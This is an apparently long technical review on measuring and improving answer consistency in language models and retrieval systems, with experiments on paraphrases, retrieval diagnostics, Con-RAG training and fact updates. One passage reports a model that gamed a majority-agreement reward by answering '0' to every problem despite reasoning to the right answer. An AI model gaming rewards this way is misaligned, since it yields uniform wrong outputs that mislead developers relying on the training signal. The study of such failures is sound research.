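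Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how large that error can be. They gave seven models the same questions under 12 templates, which differed in their instructions and answer format. For multiple-choice questions, the older scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. With this method, Google's Gemma-2 had an accuracy on a science test that ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. On mathematics problems, carefully designed matching software that could recognise equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge.

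Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the prompt is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but less well for individual questions. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates.

For answers of about a sentence, an alternative is an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Raj and colleagues kept the pairwise formula but replaced "same answer" with various measures of shared meaning, then compared the results with three people's judgements of 903 pairs of answers. Entailment correlated best with those judgements, at 0.70, against 0.32 for word overlap. General measures of similarity are risky here because "The head office is in Tallis" and "The head office is in Brennick" differ by only one word. Entailment can also hold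 in only one direction. "Tallis, Ostria" implies "Ostria", but not the reverse, so the evaluator has to decide whether one-way entailment counts as agreement.

A language-model judge suits longer or hedged answers, such as "Tallis, although some older sources give Brennick". The simplest method is to have the judge label each answer as new, stale, other or no answer, and then compare the labels. Ten wordings then need 10 judgements, instead of the 45 needed to judge every pair. The label "other" needs care because two different wrong cities would share it and count as agreeing.

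People should check a sample of the judge's labels, since labeling mistakes look like inconsistency in the system. Suppose a system answers "Tallis" every time, but the judge wrongly labels 2% of its answers as stale. Measured agreement falls to about 0.96, and the strict score over ten wordings falls to 0.82 because a fact fails if even one label is wrong.

### Faults in ParaRel's items

Faulty questions can also distort the scores. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found duplicate facts and four other kinds of fault in ParaRel before using it to study retrieval. They removed the duplicates in their revised version, ParaRel*, and marked the items with other faults so that they could compare scores with and without those items.

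The duplicates included two entries for the SNES-CD, a games console, one with Sony as its producer and one with Nintendo. A model that always answers "Sony" has perfect agreement but is marked wrong on the Nintendo entry. Such duplicates lower accuracy and the strict score but leave agreement unchanged. In the relation for official languages, 280 of 900 entries were duplicates, so Hagström and colleagues dropped the relation. That left 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

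The other faults change agreement itself. The table covers BERT-large and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model of 2023. Each cell gives agreement on affected items, then on unaffected ones.

| Fault | Example | BERT-large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping answers | Both "Glasgow" and "Scotland" are options for a birthplace | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| Unnatural pattern, in one of the two wordings | "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
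| Unnatural answer | "Solar Mass is named after Sun" | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.68 |
| Answer in the subject's name | The Nokia N9, produced by Nokia | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.76 |

Overlapping answers lower agreement because the software counts two compatible answers as a contradiction. The figures for this fault are the least certain because they compare 12 relations with 18 different ones, and the 18 may be easier. An answer contained in the subject's name raises agreement, since a model can copy it from the name without knowing the fact. An evaluator testing head office locations should therefore avoid a firm called Tallis Freight if its head office is in Tallis.

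Unnatural sentences lower agreement, but real users write them too, and Hagström and colleagues argue that a model should give the same answer despite small slips in wording. It makes sense to keep these sentences and report their results separately.

### Results on more recent models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a large paraphrase test on 13 models, all older than the current frontier. The strongest was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A language model reworded questions from four existing tests, and three filters removed rewordings that were too close to the original or had changed its meaning. People who checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed with the filters 92 to 98% of the time. The table gives results for SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and for TruthfulQA.

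| Model | Test | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B | TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 69.8% |

Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in their original wording, it got about a third wrong in at least one other wording. Average accuracy barely reflects this. When Faghih and colleagues scored each question by the most common verdict across all its paraphrases, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.4%, almost the same as on the original wording, because roughly 45 of the 1,040 questions had changed from right to wrong and about as many had changed from wrong to right. Such offsetting changes also explain how Hua and colleagues could find stable averages while many individual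 answers changed.

Larger models and models that reasoned step by step before answering were generally more consistent. Reasoning helped Qwen-3 32B on TruthfulQA, although the figures with and without it come from somewhat different sets of questions. It didn't help on SimpleQA, where the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict for 15.0% of questions without reasoning and 20.5% with it. One possible reason is that reasoning can help a model correct a misconception but not recall an obscure fact.

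Some of the measured inconsistency probably comes from the test itself. With eight or nine wordings per question, even rare grading errors lower the strict score noticeably, and hosted models can give different outputs to the same prompt even at deterministic settings. But the scores also miss some disagreement, because answers are labeled only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as the same.

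Faghih and colleagues also count the questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, and take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always recall it. The argument is reasonable for open questions with thousands of possible answers. It is weaker for Korvane, where a model choosing between two cities will sometimes say "Tallis" by chance. None of the questions concerned a fact newly added to the system. When a fact has been updated, the model may give either the old answer or the new one, so agreement could well be lower than these figures.

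## Finding where a retrieval system becomes inconsistent

When a retrieval system answers "Tallis" to one wording of a question and "Brennick" to another, the retriever may have found Korvane's notice for only one wording, or it may have found the notice for both and the generator used it only once. The agreement score for the whole system is the same in both cases. An evaluator can tell them apart by giving the generator the same documents with every wording and measuring how much of the disagreement disappears.

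### Three measurements

Researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland set out this test in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), which also introduces Con-RAG, a method for training a generator to give consistent answers. The test starts with a question q and its rewordings p₁ to pₙ. R(p) is the set of documents that the retriever returns for wording p.

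Retriever consistency measures how far the rewordings retrieve the same documents. It is the average, over all pairs of rewordings, of

|R(pᵢ) ∩ R(pⱼ)| / |R(pᵢ) ∪ R(pⱼ)|,

which is the number of documents that both rewordings retrieve divided by the number that at least one of them retrieves. If each retrieves five documents and they have three in common, there are seven different documents altogether, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

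Whole-system consistency is the average similarity between the answers

yᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(pᵢ)),

where each rewording comes with its own documents. Generator consistency is the same average for the answers

yᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(q)),

where every rewording comes with the documents that the original question retrieved. Only the wording then differs between prompts.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the generator. The retriever returned five Wikipedia passages per question. Random sampling was off. A larger Llama model wrote five rewordings of each question, and another judged whether each pair of answers was consistent.

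The model that wrote the rewordings was also given the correct answer, because without it some questions changed their meaning. A question about a person's nationality, for example, became one about ethnic background. On the question set HotpotQA, the generator gave exactly the right answer to 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of the rewordings written with the answer, and only 27.4% of those written without it. Even good machine rewordings may be too easy a test, though. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports that answers tend to change more when people reword the questions than when a model does.

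### Results on TriviaQA and MuSiQue

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, whole-system consistency was 77.8%. Giving the generator identical passages raised it to 88.5%, so about half of the disagreement remained (11.5 of 22.2 points).

| Question set | Retriever consistency | Whole-system consistency | Generator consistency | Shortfall removed | Shortfall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
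| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 10.9 | 23.6 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 21.5 | 30.3 |

MuSiQue's questions require several facts, and a search may find only some of them. Rewordings of its questions retrieved documents that were slightly more alike than those for TriviaQA, but the answers disagreed more than twice as often. The generator's lower accuracy on MuSiQue probably explains much of this, because wrong answers can differ from each other in many more ways than right ones. The generator gave exactly the right answer to 56% of the original TriviaQA questions but only 8% of the original MuSiQue ones.

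Retriever consistency does not reliably predict whether the answers will agree. TriviaQA has the lowest overlap in the table and the highest whole-system consistency. Its 32.5% score makes the overlap look smaller than it is, because two lists of five passages score 0.25 if they share two and 0.43 if they share three. Different passages can also contain the same answer. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded a system's searchable collection from one section of a web archive to seven and asked the same 400 questions before and after. On average, only 1.19 of the eight retrieved documents stayed the same, but 78.9% of the answers agreed.

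High overlap can be misleading too, since it doesn't measure the order of the documents. *Stable-RAG* (2026) found that reordering the retrieved documents can change a model's answer, even when the correct document is among them.

### What the subtraction does not prove

Fixing the documents can also change how good they are, so these results don't establish that the retriever caused 10.7 points of TriviaQA's disagreement and the generator caused 11.5. The original question's passages may be better than those a rewording retrieves, and better passages can raise agreement because right answers agree with each other. On TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy on the rewordings rose from 55.0% to 58.7% when the system was given the original question's documents, so some of the extra agreement may have come from better evidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 36.4% to 33.7%.

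The two causes can also overlap. Suppose a generator overlooks Korvane's notice only when the question has an unusual wording and the notice comes last in the prompt. Either putting the notice first for every wording or always using a plain wording would remove all the disagreement, so each part would seem responsible for 100% of the problem. An evaluator can check for this with the reverse test, LLM(q, R(pᵢ)), which keeps the original wording and changes only the documents.

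Better evidence that retrieval matters comes from a breakdown of results on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The Con-RAG researchers grouped the questions by how much the retrieved documents overlapped.

| Document overlap | Share of questions | Whole-system consistency | Generator consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% | 25.5 |
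| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% | 14.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 4.3 |

Generator consistency hardly changed for the low-overlap questions. It should have been much lower if those questions were simply harder, so the differing documents likely caused much of the disagreement. However, this comparison is between different questions, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

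### The Atlas experiments of 2023

Hagström and colleagues had already held the documents constant in 2023, in experiments on Atlas that are now mainly of historical interest. The version they studied most had 330 million parameters and retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages for each prompt. On their cleaned-up ParaRel facts, its consistency was 0.74 with retrieval and 0.60 without. Its accuracy also rose with retrieval, from 0.41 to 0.80, which alone would make it somewhat more consistent. The comparison is a little unfair because Atlas's developers had not adapted it to work without passages, but BERT-large, which never used retrieval, also had a consistency of 0.60.

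They then gave every wording of a fact the same passages, and varied whether those passages were relevant.

| Passages supplied | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording's own | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| One wording's passages, used for all | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Passages about another subject, used for all | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Random passages, used for all | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Relevant passages raised consistency without changing accuracy, so better evidence can't explain the gain. The result is therefore easier to interpret than the one on TriviaQA. However, the gain closed only about a fifth of the shortfall in consistency. Overlap between the passages retrieved for two wordings also correlated only weakly (0.16) with whether the answers matched.

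With irrelevant passages, Atlas's consistency and accuracy were almost the same as with no passages at all, even though these passages were just as stable across wordings. For example, prompts asking where the German town of Eibenstock is might all come with passages about Glencree, in Ireland. If Atlas had copied a country from them, it would have answered "Ireland" every time, with high consistency and very low accuracy. Atlas most likely ignored the passages and relied on its weights, which gave different answers to different wordings. Identical documents therefore produce agreement only if the generator takes its answer from them.

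Later studies show that retrieval can also make answers less stable. *Out of Style* (2025) tested nine language models and found that changes in formality, politeness and grammar affected them more with retrieval than without it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found that retrieval made more answers correct but also turned many stable errors into errors that depended on how the question was worded. Rewording changed the retrieved document most often for questions with unstable answers.

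This kind of instability can be a sign of partial progress. Without a store, a model might answer "Brennick" to every wording of the Korvane question. With a store that returns the notice for half the wordings, it might answer "Tallis" half the time. It would be less consistent even though it had become more accurate.

### Training the generator to agree

Con-RAG leaves the retriever as it is and trains the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely:

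1. A language model writes six wordings of a question, and each wording retrieves its own documents.
2. The generator writes four answers to each wording, with random sampling switched on, which makes 24 answers.
3. Each answer earns a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers given to the other five wordings.
4. Training makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the average for its wording, and less likely if it earned less.

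For answer oᵢⱼ, the j-th answer to wording i, the reward with n wordings and g answers to each is

rᵢⱼ = [1 / ((n − 1)g)] × Σ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ),

where the sum covers every answer oᵤₘ to the other wordings. With 24 answers, this would take 480 comparisons per question, so the researchers compare each answer with only three others, chosen at random, which takes 72. They measure similarity with BLEU, a score based on shared words, because it needs very little computation. Where the right answer is known, they add a second reward for accuracy and give the two equal weight. Open-ended questions have no single right answer, so there they use the agreement reward alone, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

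On TriviaQA, the training raised whole-system consistency from 77.8% to 91.3% and generator consistency from 88.5% to 93.0%. Exact-match accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. Part of that gain probably came from tidier formatting, since the share of outputs that contained the right answer anywhere rose less, from 74% to 83%.

The difference between whole-system and generator consistency fell from 10.7 points to 1.7, although the retriever hadn't changed and the rewordings still retrieved different passages. The original difference therefore depended partly on the generator, since a better-trained one could answer consistently despite most of the variation in its documents. On MuSiQue, whole-system consistency rose from 48.2% to 72.3%, but the difference fell only from 21.5 to 20.4 points. Perhaps the passages retrieved there more often determine whether the answer can be found, which training the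 generator can't fix.

A test on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, separated the effects of the two rewards on TriviaQA. The untrained system had a whole-system consistency of 73.0%. Training for accuracy alone raised it to 75.0%, training for agreement alone to 79.0%, and training for both to 81.8%. None of these experiments involved a fact that had changed, so they don't show whether the method would help a system adopt a new fact or make it repeat the old one more reliably.

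### Uniform but wrong answers

The agreement reward is highest for whichever answer is already most common. Suppose 60% of the answers to the other wordings of the Korvane question are "Brennick", because those wordings retrieved an old brochure, and 40% are "Tallis". If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, "Brennick" gets a reward of 0.6 and "Tallis" gets 0.4, so training pushes the model towards the outdated answer. Adding an accuracy reward of 1 for "Tallis" reverses this by raising its total to 1.4, but only if the developer has updated the answer key.

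A model can also earn the reward by giving the same uninformative answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was rewarded on science problems when its answer matched the majority of its own answers. It learned to answer "0" to every problem. On one problem, its reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still "0", and it received the full reward because all its answers agreed.

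*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training methods, cites a run in which the rewards kept rising even though their accuracy, at first roughly 0.80, had dropped to 0.48 some 260 steps later. It concludes that stabilising the training can delay a collapse but can't correct a majority that is systematically wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) also found that agreement rose quickly under majority voting without a matching rise in accuracy.

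Con-RAG showed no such collapse. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, it was trained without an accuracy reward. Its consistency still rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and a judge model rated 78% of its answers correct, up from 74%. On Natural Questions, judged accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The researchers also trained a model on one of these sets and tested it on the other, where stock answers learned in training should have failed. Its consistency still improved, and its accuracy stayed within four points of the untrained system's. They advise developers to stop training and strengthen the penalty if the word overlap between answers rises while their judged agreement or accuracy falls.

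The Con-RAG researchers argue that being consistently wrong is better than being unpredictably wrong, though they accept that consistency can make a system seem more authoritative. Their argument is hard to accept for updated facts, because a user who gets both "Tallis" and "Brennick" has a reason to check, while one who always gets "Brennick" does not. Automatic checks may also miss the error. Ganesh and colleagues found that four common methods for detecting false answers were better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones.

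### A diagnostic procedure

An evaluator can find the fault in a particular system with five tests, all using the same set of wordings:

1. Run the complete system several times on each wording. Save the retrieved documents and the exact prompt, and label each answer as new, stale, other or no answer. The repeats show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In Ning and Li's study, answers disagreed 21.1% of the time after the collection grew, but 10.9% of the time even when it had stayed the same.
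2. Run the generator on each wording with no documents, and then with only the notice. These runs give the no-update floor and the fact-in-prompt ceiling for each wording.
3. Follow the notice through the system. Check that its key sentence is still in the store after the software has split the text, that the retriever returns it, and that it reaches the final prompt.
4. Give every wording the same documents. Repeat this with each wording's documents in turn, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky search. Then keep one wording and change the documents.
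5. Keep the documents and the wording, and change only the order of the documents.

The third test matters because a fact can be lost at several points. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split texts into pieces of 80 tokens (words or parts of words) and discarded very short pieces. This removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions before any search took place, compared with 3 with 140-token pieces.

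Retrieving more text doesn't always solve the problem. When Muthyam retrieved five pieces of text instead of three, the prompt contained the answer more often (79.6% of the time instead of 74.9%), but exact-match accuracy fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The generator was a small model with a limit of 512 tokens, so current models may not show the same drop.

The table shows how to read the results for Korvane.

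| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Answers are stale only for wordings that did not retrieve the notice, and supplying the notice corrects them | The retriever is sensitive to wording |
| Every answer is "Brennick", and no wording retrieves the notice | The notice is missing from the store, lost its key sentence when the software split it, or ranks too low |
| The retriever returns the notice, but it is not in the final prompt | The software cut it to save space |
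| Answers vary with the wording although the documents and their order are the same | The generator is sensitive to wording |
| Answers vary when only the order of the documents changes | The generator is sensitive to order |
| The generator answers "Tallis" with the notice alone, but "Brennick" when other documents come with it | The other documents distract it or contradict the notice, as an old entry in the same store might |
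| The generator answers "Brennick" even with the notice alone | The generator does not use the notice, or the question is faulty |
| Answers vary as much between repeats as between wordings | Random variation, not wording |
| Documents differ, but every answer is "Tallis" | None |

Several faults can occur together, and they may differ between kinds of rewording. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in a whole system's accuracy with changes in its retriever's performance and in its generator's performance when given only correct documents. On Natural Questions, the system's results correlated more strongly with the retriever's for every kind of rewording. On biomedical questions, they correlated more strongly with the retriever's when the question contained typing errors, but with the generator's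 when it was vague, more formal or padded with detail. All the correlations were 0.40 or lower, so these are only tendencies, but they are a good reason to fill in the table separately for each kind of rewording.

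## Finding why a fact trained into the weights is used in some contexts only

If developers train Korvane's move into a model's weights, the evaluator has no retrieved documents to inspect when the answers disagree. A model that answers "Tallis" to one question and "Brennick" to another may never have learned about the move properly. It may have learned the fact but give the new city only for some wordings of the question. Or it may have used the fact well at first and lost that ability when developers trained it on something else. Extra training on the same sentence can help with the first failure but does little for the other two, so it helps to know which one occurred.

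### Whether the model learned the fact

The easiest test of a trained fact is to give the model the text it learned from, up to just before the answer, and see how it continues. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, one prompt had the model complete the original passage, and another had it answer a question placed after the passage. The researchers collected eight answers per prompt and counted the fact as encoded, or stored in the weights, if more than half of the gradable answers to either prompt were right. They counted it as known only if the model passed the same threshold on four ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these followed the direction of the article, such as where Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig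 at the Boardwalk club.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts without step-by-step reasoning, and 11 to 12% with it. For models like these, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

To run this test on Korvane, an evaluator can cut off a training document just before "Tallis" and have the trained model complete it. The original model should complete the same text, to check whether the passage makes the answer easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues switch reasoning off for this step because a model can sometimes work out a fact it has not stored.

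A model may also recognise a fact before it can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts in ten rewordings each. After every epoch (one pass through the training text), they asked each model to give the answer, to confirm the right answer and to reject a wrong one. Recognition consistently came first. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. The training loss could fall smoothly while a model recognised facts it couldn't produce, so it didn't reveal this stage.

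The same gap exists in a much larger model. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013, but in yes-or-no questions it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. An evaluator needs to ask about both correct and incorrect answers, because a model that agrees with everything would accept every correct one. For Korvane, the evaluator should score Brennick, the old answer, separately from other wrong cities, because after an update a model may accept it as well as the new answer.

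### The same fact in different request forms

A request form is the pattern of text used to ask for a fact, such as a question, a list entry or an unfinished sentence. If a model completes "The capital of X is" but not "- Capital of X:", it may have learned the fact too weakly, or it may not have learned to answer requests in the list form. Ordinary training teaches the fact and the form together, so the result fits either explanation.

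In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these two kinds of learning in an experiment on copies of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They invented 2,000 country-capital pairs and divided them into two sets of 1,000.

1. In the first stage, one copy saw the first set only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same capitals in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"). The two copies received the same amount of text.
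2. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the second set, written only as statements. They saw each capital about eleven times.
3. The researchers then tested 300 capitals from the second set in eight forms. Apart from the plain statement, neither copy had seen any of these forms in training.

The table gives the share of capitals that each copy produced exactly, averaged over eight training runs.

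| Request form | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

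Both copies had learned the capitals equally well, as far as the researchers could measure. They completed the training sentence almost perfectly and gave the right answer there a similar probability. The difference on the list entry, 0% against 97.7%, must therefore come from the first stage, before either copy was trained on these capitals. The statement-only copy still scored 0% on the list entry after four times as many updates on the statements.

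The first stage seems to have taught a general skill. Average accuracy on the list entry and "The capital of X:" was still 68% when Jang and colleagues used wrong capitals in that stage, and 94% when they used currencies, compared with 1% for the statement-only copy. In another test, they wrote 5% of the second set in the five forms and left the rest as statements. The copy then completed the list entry correctly for 38% of the capitals that had appeared only as statements. When they instead reworded 5% of the capitals as other ordinary sentences, the figure was 0.3%.

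The last few words before the answer mattered most. Changing the list entry's colon to "is" raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Across a larger group of forms, average accuracy was 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence, 42% when the last two did, 59% for three and 97% for four. Placing a 30-token passage on another subject before the request made little difference.

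Test questions can therefore look varied but fail to reveal the problem. "The city where Korvane has its head office is" and "I know that the city where Korvane has its head office is" differ in length but end with the same words. An evaluator should also include a form field such as "Korvane head office:" and a row from a table, since software often uses these formats to request facts.

### Changing the state before the answer

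For each token of a prompt, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model predicts the next word from the state at the last token, which Jang and colleagues call the context state. They gave the statement-only copy the list entry and replaced its context state in one layer with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy on the list entry rose from 0% to 96.3%. Putting the list entry's context state into the statement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Accuracy on the list entry did not change when they used a random state of the same size, or when they replaced the state at the country's name instead.

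To test whether the transplanted state contained the answer, Jang and colleagues took it from a prompt about a different country. Accuracy was still 95.1%, and a state from a prompt about a currency gave 94.6%. The right capital must therefore have come from the copy's own weights and the rest of the prompt, and the new state only made the copy produce it. Adding a single direction to the failing state reproduced most of the effect, giving 92.1% accuracy. This direction was the average difference between states from prompts ending in "is" and states from prompts ending in a colon, computed from prompts that said "value" instead of "capital".

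They also shifted the context state during training. The statement-only copy read the same sentences about the second set of capitals, but the researchers moved its state towards those produced by other request forms. They then tested the copy with the shift removed. Its accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift, was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one.

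These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and the answers changed with it. They show that a small model can have a fact in its weights and still fail every time on a particular form. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions do not explain every failure of recall. An evaluator also needs access to the model's internals to repeat them.

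The size of the effect depends on what a model has already learned about the form. Without the five-form stage, Llama-3.2-1B answered the list entry 4.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-1.5B 60.3%. Large assistants were trained on far more forms than either. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests. Those tests compared overall scores, though, and Faghih and colleagues' results show that many individual answers can change while the average stays the same. Calderon and colleagues also tested only ordinary questions, nothing as abrupt as a list entry.

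Other differences did matter in large models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the article's direction and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of encoded facts from popular pages but 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones. Korvane's move would probably behave like a rare fact, so "Which company has its head office in Tallis?" belongs in the test, provided only one company has its head office there.

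### Repeated statements and varied examples

A model that can state a fact in several forms may still be unable to use it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with the invented facts and five question types described earlier, which range from simple recall to questions that combine the new fact with other knowledge. They trained each fact into Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in one of two ways. Repeated-statement training used one sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 different texts, including rewordings, questions with answers, a practical consequence of the fact, and a contrast with what people would expect.

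After a model was trained on one fact, its lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than its strict accuracy with repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher with varied examples. Results were similar for a model twice the size, and for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Models trained on repeated statements could therefore often state the fact without giving the conclusion the question asked for.

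Repetition brought no consistent improvement on the harder questions even with eight times as many training steps. To check whether the varied examples had helped because they included worked conclusions, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so variety helped even without worked conclusions. Synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a statement as true, also relies on variety.

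### Twenty facts in succession

A deployed model would receive many updates, so O'Neill and colleagues trained twenty facts one after another. They trained a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. After the twentieth, they tested the model on the first nineteen, grading strictly and leaving out the counterfactual questions. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had trained every fact with repeated statements, and 46% when they had used varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

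Training on varied examples might have protected the earlier facts either by storing each one more securely or by doing less damage when later facts were added. To test both possibilities, the researchers trained one original fact and then ten later ones, choosing separately for the original and the later facts whether to use varied examples. They repeated this for 24 original facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact after all the training.

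| Training of the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Using them for the original fact lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero.

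Among the facts that the model got wrong on every question after twenty rounds of repeated statements, 68.8% of the incorrect answers contained material from a later fact. This is probably because a model trained repeatedly on one sentence learns to produce that sentence whatever the question is. For example, it might answer a question about Korvane's head office by describing whichever company it was trained on most recently. Varied examples link each new fact to questions about that fact, so the model can more easily recall older facts when asked about them.

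The size of the updates may also contribute. Training on one sentence moves the weights further than training for the same number of steps on different examples, and larger movements generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not hold update size constant, so their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of variety.

Changing the training method helped less. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the new fact in its prompt. After training on twenty facts, its strict accuracy was 13% when it imitated answers prepared in advance and 27 to 31% when it trained on answers it generated itself. When successive LoRA updates were forced to overlap less, the model scored 46.7% on application and composition questions, against 44.4% without the constraint. That difference is too small to count as an improvement.

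A good score immediately after training is therefore weak evidence of how long the model will be able to use the fact about Korvane's move. That depends heavily on what the developer trains the model on next.

### Traces of forgotten facts

A model that stops answering questions about a fact may still find a statement of it more probable than it originally did. O'Neill and colleagues followed one standard statement of each fact through all twenty rounds. If ℓ is the log-probability that the model assigns to the statement,

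share retained = (ℓ now − ℓ in the original model) / (ℓ just after training − ℓ in the original model).

Suppose ℓ is −40 in the original model, −10 just after training and −19.3 after twenty facts. The share retained is 20.7/30, or 0.69. The researchers found the same median share in 54 cases where training on repeated statements had left the model unable to answer any question about the fact.

A retained share of 69% is less than it sounds because the scale is logarithmic. In the example, the statement is about a billion times more probable than it was originally, but 11,000 times less probable than it was just after training. The remaining gain might not be specific to the fact, because the later training might have made all short statements of this kind more probable. An evaluator can check by scoring the Korvane statement with Tallis, with Brennick and with an unrelated city. If only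 the Tallis version is more probable than it was originally, the model has kept something about the move.

O'Neill and colleagues also checked for general damage to the model. After twenty rounds of training with varied examples, accuracy on a mixed set of unrelated tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model could still answer 77.4% of application and composition questions when the researchers put the relevant fact back in its prompt. But nearly all the forgotten facts with a measurable trace came from repeated-statement training, so this check does not rule out more serious damage from that kind of training.

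Log-probabilities alone don't show that the answer can be recovered. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) uses a stronger test on a model whose accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a second. The researchers retrained saved copies of the model for one epoch on half of the first task's data and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end. The retraining data didn't include the answers to the test questions, so the copies must have retained them.

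### Recall from one checkpoint to the next

Developers commonly judge continued pretraining by its loss and test the model's knowledge only at the end. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every epoch. They trained three models on recent revisions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages and asked the same 1,000 questions about 100 people and places each time. The table shows the results for OLMo 7B, trained with LoRA. Perplexity measures prediction error and is derived from the loss. The last column gives the number of people and places on which the model scored at least 60%.

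| Epoch | Perplexity | Average recall | People and places at 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 41% | 17 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45% | 27 |
| 4 | 8.05 | 41% | 25 |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39% | 21 |
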